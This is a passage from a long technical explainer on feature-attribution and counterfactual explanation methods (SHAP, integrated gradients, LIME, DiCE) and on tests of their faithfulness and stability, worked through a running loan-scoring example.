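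Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing and colleagues, who recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version runs the model on applicants who could hardly exist. The interventional version is still the better choice for a lender who wants to find out what this model responds to, because the conditional version can credit a feature the model ignores if that feature tends to accompany one the model uses. SHAP's original definition is conditional, but Lundberg and Lee's practical shortcuts treat the features as independent, which in effect makes the calculation interventional. Readers cannot tell which version produced a report's "SHAP values" unless the report specifies it.

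### Exact, sampled and tree versions

An exact calculation with *d* features needs 2ᵈ combinations, so two features need the four in the table and twenty need about a million. Exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond twenty features, according to Sarpong and Commey. If the module uses background data instead of a single baseline applicant, it also has to run the model many times for each combination.

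The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. The estimate has no systematic error and varies less as the number of orders grows. But if the lender draws only one order and gets "income first", the module would report 0.20 for income and 0.50 for debt. These also add up to 0.70, since the total is right for every order, so the lender cannot detect that the sample was too small by checking the sum.

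Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, obtains the values by fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. A copy that keeps *k* of the *d* features has the weight

*(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]*

where *C(d, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. The weight is infinite for the copy that keeps everything and the copy that keeps nothing, so the fit has to match the applicant's score and the baseline's exactly. In the loan case this gives

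*score = 0.10 + 0.30 (if income is low) + 0.40 (if debt is high)*

The coefficients are the same as in the equally weighted fit, but the starting value is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The formula now gives the applicant exactly 0.80. All the error is now in the two middle cells, where the formula gives 0.40 and 0.50 but the true scores are 0.30 and 0.40. An exact match for the applicant therefore doesn't show that the formula is accurate for her neighbours.

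Lundberg and Lee report that Kernel SHAP reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than drawing feature orders at random. They also report from user studies that SHAP agrees better with human intuition than several earlier methods, which is evidence that its explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful to the model.

For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling. It follows the branches of each tree and tracks the results for every combination of features, which takes time proportional to *T × L × D²* for *T* trees with *L* leaves and a depth of *D*. A forest of 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6 would need on the order of two million steps, regardless of the number of features. Sarpong and Commey note that TreeSHAP has an interventional version and a "path-dependent" one, which estimates the missing features from how the training data split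 at each branch. The two versions give different numbers when features are correlated, so TreeSHAP is exact only in the sense that it computes the chosen definition without sampling error.

### Integrated gradients

A neural network allows a more direct approach, because software can compute its gradients. But ranking features by the size of the gradient at the input can miss important ones, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, so the feature seems irrelevant, although it accounts for the whole difference between the output there and the output at a baseline of 0.

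Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input. With *x* for the input, *x′* for the baseline and *F* for the network, the attribution to feature *i* is

*(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα, with α going from 0 to 1*

The lender's table has no gradients, because nobody can be halfway between "low" and "high" in it. Suppose the lender replaces it with a smooth formula in which *a* measures how low the income is and *b* how high the debt is, both from 0 to 1:

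*score = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.30b + 0.20ab*

When *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, this gives the four scores in the table. The gradient for income is 0.20 + 0.20*b*. Along the straight path, *a* and *b* rise together, so this gradient rises from 0.20 at the baseline to 0.40 at the applicant and averages 0.30. The gradient for debt rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and averages 0.40. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, and both satisfy completeness.

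Integrated gradients and Shapley values can attribute the same output differently. Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributes as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values, while Shapley values average over routes that switch one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller all along the path. Shapley's rule attributes half to each input, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

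In practice the module computes gradients at a limited number of points and adds them up. With twenty evenly spaced points ending at the applicant, the smooth loan formula gives 0.305 for income and 0.405 for debt, which sum to 0.71 instead of 0.70. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this gap and adding points if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness is a useful test of the arithmetic here, unlike in the Shapley calculation that drew a single order, but it does not test the choice of baseline or path.

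The paper suggests a black picture as the baseline for images, and an input in which every word's numerical representation is zero as the baseline for text. The network's output for a baseline should be near zero, but that alone is not enough. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions might reflect its peculiarities.

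The case for integrated gradients, like the case for SHAP, rests on formal requirements. One is that two networks with the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT, which IBM gives as an example of traceability, does not meet this requirement. The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain sets of requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and it offers four replacement proofs with different requirements. Integrated gradients is still a defensible choice, but so are several other methods.

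Better evidence of its usefulness comes from a chemistry network that Sundararajan and colleagues examined. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, which should have affected the result. The team inspected the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As with the newsgroup posts, the attributions gave grounds for suspicion, but settling the matter took a separate inspection. Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not describe how features interact or what logic the network applies. In the loan case, the values 0.30 and 0.40 do not show that either change alone would have been enough.

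### Counterfactual search

The refused applicant may care less about how the 0.70 is divided up than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people this directly. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. Such a statement gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.

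The search is short for the lender's model. Either an adequate income or low debt would have been enough, so there are two valid counterfactuals that each change only one fact. Changing both would also have worked, but it is more than she needs.

A model with many numerical inputs requires a systematic search. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input *x′* that minimises

*λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)*

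where *y′* is the desired score. The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second keeps the altered input close to the real one. The software raises *λ* step by step until the output is near enough to the target. It starts from several random points, since a search can get stuck, and the different results can serve as alternative explanations. The paper's title refers to what the applicant has to understand. The search itself used gradients of the network, so the lender still needs access to it.

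Someone must choose a scale before the software can calculate whether £15,000 more income or £4,000 less debt is the "closer" change. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of people's values from the median. If that is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, the income change counts as 1.5 and the debt change as 2, so the software would report the income change first. The method then adds the scaled changes for all features without squaring them, which favours explanations that change only a few features.

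An experiment in the paper shows how much the explanation depends on these details. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give five students an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned impossible values, such as 0.3 for race, which could only be 0 or 1 in the data. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an average of 8.4. With the scaled distance, only the exam score and race changed. One Black student's explanation was that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been "white".

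That result is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But, as the paper stresses, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In the lender's table, for example, "With an adequate income you would have been accepted" is true and does not mention debt, although debt matters just as much to the outcome.

Wachter and colleagues claim three uses for such explanations: helping people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change. The second claim is strong in the case of the clerk's mistake, since a letter stating that low debt would have led to acceptance gives the applicant a reason to check that entry. The third claim is weaker because the search treats inputs as if each could change independently. This works for typing errors, but a change in a person's life can affect several inputs at once. A higher income may require a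 new job, for example, and a new job may reduce the "years with current employer" that the model also uses.

A single counterfactual may also be useless to its recipient, for instance if it requires her to be younger. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several at once. Their method, DiCE, has an open-source implementation from Microsoft. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) describes DiCE's weighted objective, which has three parts: each counterfactual should come close to the desired outcome, stay close to the original input and differ from the others. If the lender asked DiCE for two counterfactuals, the third part would favour one about income and one about debt over two about income.

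Mothilal and colleagues report that on four real-world datasets DiCE produced more varied sets of counterfactuals than earlier methods that aimed at diversity. Variety is easy to measure, but whether a change is feasible depends on facts about the person that the model may not have. DiCE remains a common starting point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still uses its definition. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes a newer tool, CFNOW, which first finds any change that flips the decision and then refines that change. CFNOW handles images and text as well as tables.

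### With every decision or on request

A lender can run the module each time the model scores an application, or only when somebody asks for an explanation. The computation needed for one explanation varies enormously between methods. Where the number of features matters, the figures below assume a model with 50.

| Method | Access | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | 5,000 runs of the model in the 2016 timings |
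| Shapley values, exact | Outputs | More than a quadrillion combinations |
| Shapley values, 1,000 random orders | Outputs | About 50,000 runs |
| TreeSHAP | The trees | About 2 million steps for the forest of 1,000 trees |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Counterfactual search | Gradients in Wachter and colleagues' version | No fixed number; several searches from random starts |

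If the lender scores 10,000 applications a day and runs LIME on each one with 5,000 copies, the model has to run 50 million extra times. That may be acceptable for a small model on the lender's own computers, but probably not for a large model whose supplier charges per use. TreeSHAP needs little enough computation for routine use with many tree models, which is a practical reason for its appeal, apart from the theory.

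Computing explanations only on request saves most of this work, since few applicants ask for one. But the module then needs everything required to replay the decision, plus the same baseline. If a supplier hosts the model and may withdraw it, the bank may be able to compute an explanation only at the time of the decision.

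## Do post-hoc explanations report what the model actually responded to?

An organisation that stores explanations with its decisions needs to know whether those explanations are faithful. The lender can check its explanations against its table, but for most models nobody has a record of the true reasons for an output. If such a record existed, there would be little need for an explainability module.

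The pointing game, a common benchmark, tests explanations against human judgement. It checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object in a photograph, such as a dog. But the network may have recognised the dog from the lawn it was standing on. A map that highlighted the dog would then get full marks even though the network had responded to the lawn. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn that such scores confuse plausibility with faithfulness.

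Better tests change the model, the input or the training data in a known way and compare the explanation with the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in these terms, with two conditions. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and training must have included inputs changed in that way. An explanation is therefore faithful only with respect to particular changes. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition and that methods which blank out parts of the input fail the second. The second criticism is fair for a photograph with a region blanked out, but too broad for the lender, whose altered applications are all ordinary ones.

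### Randomising the weights

Destroying what a model has learned should change the explanations of it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn so that the most important pixels stand out. The team replaced the weights (learned values) of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked back towards the input in 17 stages, comparing new maps with the originals at each stage. They also tested smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

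When the team randomised parts of the network, the maps of plain gradients changed, and so did those of Grad-CAM, which marks regions of the image using the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the team randomised, so they could not help anyone find a fault in what the network had learned.

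Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled, and when the team took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so features of the photograph appear in the map even if the gradients are noise.

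In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the answer. The team also ran an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, and got images strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

### The dispute over randomisation

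Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the images used in the 2018 test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so correct maps of a trained network and an untrained one might both highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this test. It highlighted just the espresso for the network trained on this task, and both photographs for networks without that training. However, the evidence consists largely of example pictures, which readers have to judge by eye.

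Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem in how the test measures change. A map of pure noise contains no information, but it scores excellently because it resembles no other map. The gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, which helps to explain their good results. The team also pointed out that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. When the team instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, the ranking reversed, and guided backpropagation clearly beat both plain and integrated gradients.

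These objections are reasons against using the test to rank methods. They are a weaker defense of a method whose maps never change, because the argument about lower layers no longer applies once the whole network is random. But passing the test is weak evidence for a method if noise can also produce a pass.

Recent results are still mixed. *FedXCrop* (2026), which concerns a system for recognising crop diseases, applied the test to 40 images of apple plants. When only the final classifying layer was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. The correlation was 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were also randomised. SmoothGrad was also better at locating the diseased spots, but the paper warns readers to give this little weight because much of the SmoothGrad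 map comes from the structure of the image, not from what the classifier learned.

The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a method called SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of VGG16, another image network. The maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00, so they barely changed by that measure. Their score was only 0.45 to 0.56 on structural similarity, which compares the two images patch by patch.

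### Deleting features

The deletion test keeps the model fixed and removes pixels or words from the input, from highest attribution to lowest, running the model after each removal. If the attributions are faithful, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, in which case the output should rise quickly.

Deletion tests, like the Shapley calculation, have to replace a deleted feature with something. A black square in a photograph may lower the score because it hides the dog, or because the network's training photographs contained no black squares. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests depends heavily on the replacement, so a claim that one method performs best on deletion means little unless the replacement is also reported.

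Even an output that behaves as expected can mislead, because the network may process the altered image by a different internal route from the original. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares the internal computation on the two images. It also checks whether an explanation's mask, laid over a black picture, produces evidence for the label without any photograph.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sarpong and Commey consider one of the more defensible tests. The tester deletes the highest-ranked features throughout the training data, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. Both models were trained on data with gaps, so a larger loss of accuracy after deleting the highest-ranked features suggests that those features carried useful information. Every comparison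 requires more training, which limits the test to small problems. The test also examines a different model from the one in dispute. Suppose the lender's model relies on postcodes and the data also contain street names. A new model trained without postcodes could learn the same pattern from the street names and be just as accurate. The test would then suggest that postcodes hardly matter, even though they determined the original decisions.

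Some of the error in a deletion or insertion test comes from the format of the explanation. In the original loan example, the Shapley values of 0.30 for income and 0.40 for debt match the joint effect of 0.70 but miss the separate effects, 0.20 and 0.30, by 0.10 each, a total error of 0.20. Using 0.20 and 0.30 instead would match the separate effects but miss the joint effect by 0.20, and no pair of numbers has a smaller total error. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for networks that explain themselves by adding up one contribution per feature, and in its calculations the smallest possible error grows exponentially with the number of features. It also proves that contributions from suitably chosen groups of features can reduce the error to zero. For the lender, that would mean adding a third entry for low income and high debt together.

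The tests involve so many choices that they often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked last on another.

### Planting a reason

A tester can create the missing record of what a model relied on by building a known dependence into it. Bastings and colleagues do this with text, as Sarpong and Commey describe. They add shortcuts to the training data, such as a word associated with one label, and confirm that the trained model uses them. Then they check whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut words among the most important. The espresso and baboon task works in much the same way.

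The lender could train a copy of its model on data in which Tuesday applications do worse, confirm that changing the day changes the copy's output, and check whether the explainability module reports the effect. If the module misses an effect that the lender planted, it is unlikely to find one that nobody suspects. A success is harder to interpret, because a planted effect is usually strong and confined to one feature, while a real fault may be spread over twenty, and because testers plant only the faults they can think of.

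### One attribution, different models

Tests like these examine methods one at a time, but a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get from its own function alone.

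A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a lender scores applicants on a single feature *x*, the share of their existing credit limit that they have used, with the formula

*f(x) = 0.5 + x(x − 1)*

The baseline is someone who has used none of their available credit, so *x* = 0 and the score is 0.50. An applicant who has used all of hers, with *x* = 1, also scores 0.50, and the lender refuses her because its cut-off is 0.50. Attributions must sum to the difference between her score and the baseline score, so *x*, the only feature, gets an attribution of 0.

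A reader would naturally conclude that her use of credit did not matter. But the slope of the formula is 2*x* − 1, which is 1 at her position. If she paid off a tenth of her limit, she would score 0.41 and get the loan. Two other models would give her the same attribution:

| Model | Score at baseline (*x* = 0) | Score at *x* = 0.9 | Her score (*x* = 1) | Attribution | Slope at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
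| 0.5 + *x*(*x* − 1) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 − *x*(*x* − 1) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |

Paying off some debt would help her under one model, make no difference under another, and hurt her under a third. Someone who sees only the 0 cannot tell which of the three models applies.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any input, any model behaviour near it and any attribution value, a rich enough class of models contains one that has both that behaviour and that value. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution takes the required value. The class therefore always contains two models with the same attribution, one whose output rises near the input as the feature increases and one whose output falls, and any rule for interpreting the attribution gives the same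 answer for both.

They state the result as a hypothesis test in which a user must decide from an attribution whether the model's output rises or falls with a feature. The user's chance of being right about the hardest rising model to recognise, plus the chance of being right about the hardest falling model, is at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, a half for each, so by this measure the user can do no better with the attribution than by tossing a coin.

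The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do. The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and most attribution methods describe such a model correctly. It also does not apply to the lender's original table, where each feature has only two values.

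The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and real models might be easier. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this in two ways, first by proving an average result for a very simple family of curves, *axⁿ − x*, with *a* drawn at random. Under their conditions on the input and baseline, the attribution gave the wrong sign for the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three of them small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They used the results to test whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed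 close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, every method was about as good as guessing, though treating each pixel as a separate feature makes that a harsh test.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar weakness in predicting direction. The experiment changed 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with attributions. In the linear version, SHAP and integrated gradients correlated moderately with the size of the effects (0.26), but their correlation with the direction was close to zero. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

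This concerns what a reader can infer from an attribution without knowing anything else about the model. SHAP's value of 0 for the applicant correctly shows that her score equals the baseline's, but people can misread such values. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on a measure of survival. The rules may have had no effect, but that does not follow from the values.

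### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva make a related case against SHAP in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), using small classifiers that readers can check by hand. They look for the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to none of these sets. They find classifiers in which irrelevant features have larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

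It is easy to construct a loan model with this property:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Joint application | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Single applicant | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In this example, a joint application with low debt scores 0.30, as does every joint application regardless of debt. The background data contains all four kinds of application (joint or not, with low or high debt) in equal numbers, and their average score is 0.40. Learning first that the application is joint moves the expected score from 0.40 to 0.30, and learning that its debt is low then changes nothing. In the other order, low debt moves the expected score from 0.40 to 0.20, and joint status moves it back up to 0.30. Averaged over the two orders, joint status contributes 0 and low debt contributes −0.10. A chart of these contributions would show debt as the only factor, although changing the debt could not alter this application's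 score.

A defender of SHAP can reply that its values divide up the difference between this score and the average, rather than identify what the model responded to. A reader who doesn't yet know that the application is joint does learn something about that difference from the low debt. The defender can also choose a more suitable baseline. If the baseline is a single applicant with low debt, who scores 0.10, SHAP assigns 0.20 to the joint application and 0 to debt.

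The reply is mathematically sound, but it does not answer the practical objection. The applicants and officials who read such charts will mostly want to know what the score depended on in this case, and the chart gives them the wrong feature. Choosing a baseline that corrects this requires already knowing what the score depended on, and running the model is a simpler way to find that out.

### Querying the model

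Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then querying the model directly. A usable question specifies the feature, the change to make, what stays fixed and how large an effect counts. For the joint application, two runs are enough. Setting debt to high leaves the score at 0.30, and changing to a single applicant lowers it to 0.10.

A feature with many possible values takes more runs. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the score changes by more than *ε* when a feature moves by up to *δ*. It tries *n* random values in that range and reports a dependence if any run shows a change larger than *ε*. There are no false alarms, because the lender has seen the change happen. If the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of the feature, the test detects a real dependence with a probability of at least

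*1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ*

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, the chance after *n* runs is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% for five runs. The number of runs needed rises quickly when several features may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a chance above 90%. The lender may also not know *L* for its model. A change it observes is then still conclusive, but it cannot tell how much evidence a failure to find one provides.

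The bank can use the same approach to test whether the customer's age affected the mortgage recommendation. It would change only the age in the prompt and run each version, say, 100 times, because the assistant's answers vary. If the assistant recommended the unsuitable mortgage in 60 runs at the real age of 68 and in 20 runs at 40, age made a difference. A difference between 60 and 57 would be well within chance. The bank has to decide what else in the prompt should change, because a 40-year-old customer who mentions her pension is an odd case. This is the problem of unrealistic inputs again, but here the bank can see the input and judge whether the comparison is fair.

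Direct queries test only the inputs that somebody thinks to change. If a model gives higher scores on Tuesdays, changing the day reveals it in one run, but few people would think to try that. An attribution covers every input at once and may list "Tuesday", as LIME listed "Posting" for the newsgroup classifier. The lender can then change the day and see whether the score changes.

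## Does an explanation survive a change of method, settings or model version?

If LIME lists "Tuesday" near the top and SHAP lists it near the bottom, the lender has to decide whether the day is worth checking. Data scientists often face such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 of them at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

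### Different methods, same output

All but one of the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the *k* highest-ranked features in two explanations:

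- Feature agreement is the share of the *k* features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. Suppose one method's top three features for a loan refusal are high debt (+), low income (+) and long employment (−), and another method's are low income (+), high debt (+) and age (+). Feature agreement and sign agreement are both two thirds, but rank agreement is zero.

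The team applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes US criminal defendants using only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German loan applications, which have 20 features, and stronger still on news articles, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But when the team compared gradient methods pixel by pixel, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

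Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, but the two pairs disagreed. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad ignore each feature's distance from its baseline, while the other two methods give a low attribution to a feature close to its baseline value, even if the slope is steep. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which formal requirements one prefers.

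That defence is fair, but it only helps users who know which question they are asking. Krishna's team also showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. SHAP and integrated gradients, for example, are both subject to the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved, so they can agree and both be misleading.

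### One method, different settings

A single method can also give conflicting results when its settings change. So far the baseline for the refused applicant's Shapley values has been someone with an adequate income and low debt, which gives 0.30 for income and 0.40 for debt. Suppose the lender instead uses a group in which everyone has an adequate income and half have high debt. The group's average score is 0.25, halfway between 0.10 and 0.40, so the attributions must now add up to 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. If the module switches income first, the average score rises from 0.25 to 0.55, the average of the two low-income cells in the lender's table.

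| Order of switching | Low income adds | High debt adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

For the same model and applicant, the larger factor was debt before and is income now. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different baselines. The earlier one explains why she scored higher than someone with an adequate income and low debt. This one explains why she scored higher than the average member of a group in which nobody has a low income but half have high debt. Her debt distinguishes her less from that group, so it gets a smaller share of the difference in score.

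The explanation also depends on how the method treats absent features. Suppose the baseline is all of the lender's applicants, half of whom have a low income. Nine in ten low-income applicants have high debt, compared with one in ten of the rest, and the average score is 0.44. The interventional approach attributes 0.155 to income and 0.205 to debt. The conditional approach, which accounts for the link between income and debt, attributes 0.175 and 0.185, reducing the gap from 0.05 to 0.01.

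Random sampling can change an explanation even when the question stays the same. If the baseline group is large, a module may save time by drawing a few members at random and averaging the results. In the group where half have high debt, comparison with a low-debt member gives 0.30 for income and 0.40 for debt, while comparison with a high-debt member gives 0.40 for income and 0 for debt. If the module draws only two people, there is a one in four chance that both have low debt, which makes debt the larger factor. The chance that debt comes out larger falls to one in sixteen with four people and about one in a hundred with ten.

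Such variation is common in practice. Whang and Stoyanovich (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same trained models and inputs with realistic amounts of computation. The explanations differed substantially between runs, even when the model was highly confident in its output. Replacing the background data with a few representative points made the runs more alike, but they could then repeat the same error, giving explanations that differed from those based on the actual data.

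LIME's results also depend on how wide a neighbourhood around the input it uses. Wachter and colleagues use a simple curve to show that a narrow neighbourhood and a wide one can give opposite explanations. In the earlier lender example, the formula for the share of credit used was 0.5 + *x*(*x* − 1), and the applicant had used all of her credit (*x* = 1). A straight line fitted to the formula between *x* = 0.9 and *x* = 1 has a slope of 0.9, so credit use appears to raise her score steeply. A line fitted between 0 and 1 has a slope of 0, so it appears not to matter.

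Even routine data preparation can change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Patel then left the forest unchanged but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. In one scheme, everyone from 44 to 90 became 67. For 120 people and six banding schemes, Patel compared the change in the attribution for age with the variation from rerunning the same method. The change exceeded this variation in all six schemes for Kernel SHAP but in only two for LIME, which also varied more from run to run.

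SHAP's value for age changed substantially for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the scheme, although their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features barely changed, which suggests that a lender can rely more on "age was the third most important factor" than on the exact SHAP value. Patel points out that the forest did receive a different age, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation method is at fault. It does show that a module needs a record of how the lender prepared the inputs.

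### Models that fit equally well

The lender can remove sampling noise by fixing the random seed, and it can use the same method and baseline for every applicant. Its explanations could still vary whenever it retrained the model. For many prediction problems, many different models fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

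*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines "multiplicity" with two thresholds. Two models exhibit it if their performance differs by no more than the first threshold on every chosen measure, but their predictions, or the explanations of those predictions, differ by more than the second. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) instead proposes comparing models produced by the same selection process, because that process also reflects what the developers already knew about the problem.

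*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), later published at the peer-reviewed machine-learning conference ICML, measured how much predictions differ between models of similar accuracy. On the COMPAS data, a model 1% less accurate than the best one gave a conflicting prediction for over 17% of people. Across all the competing models, the predictions for 44% of people depended on which model was chosen. The paper therefore warns against using one model's explanation to draw conclusions about what causes reoffending. Likewise, a correct explanation of why a model refused a loan applicant may be a poor explanation of why people fail to repay.

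Explanations can conflict even when predictions agree. Suppose nearly all the lender's past borrowers had either an adequate income and low debt or a low income and high debt. The following two models would be about equally accurate, because their predictions differ only for the few people in the middle columns.

| | Adequate income, low debt | Adequate income, high debt | Low income, low debt | Low income, high debt |
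|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (the lender's) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

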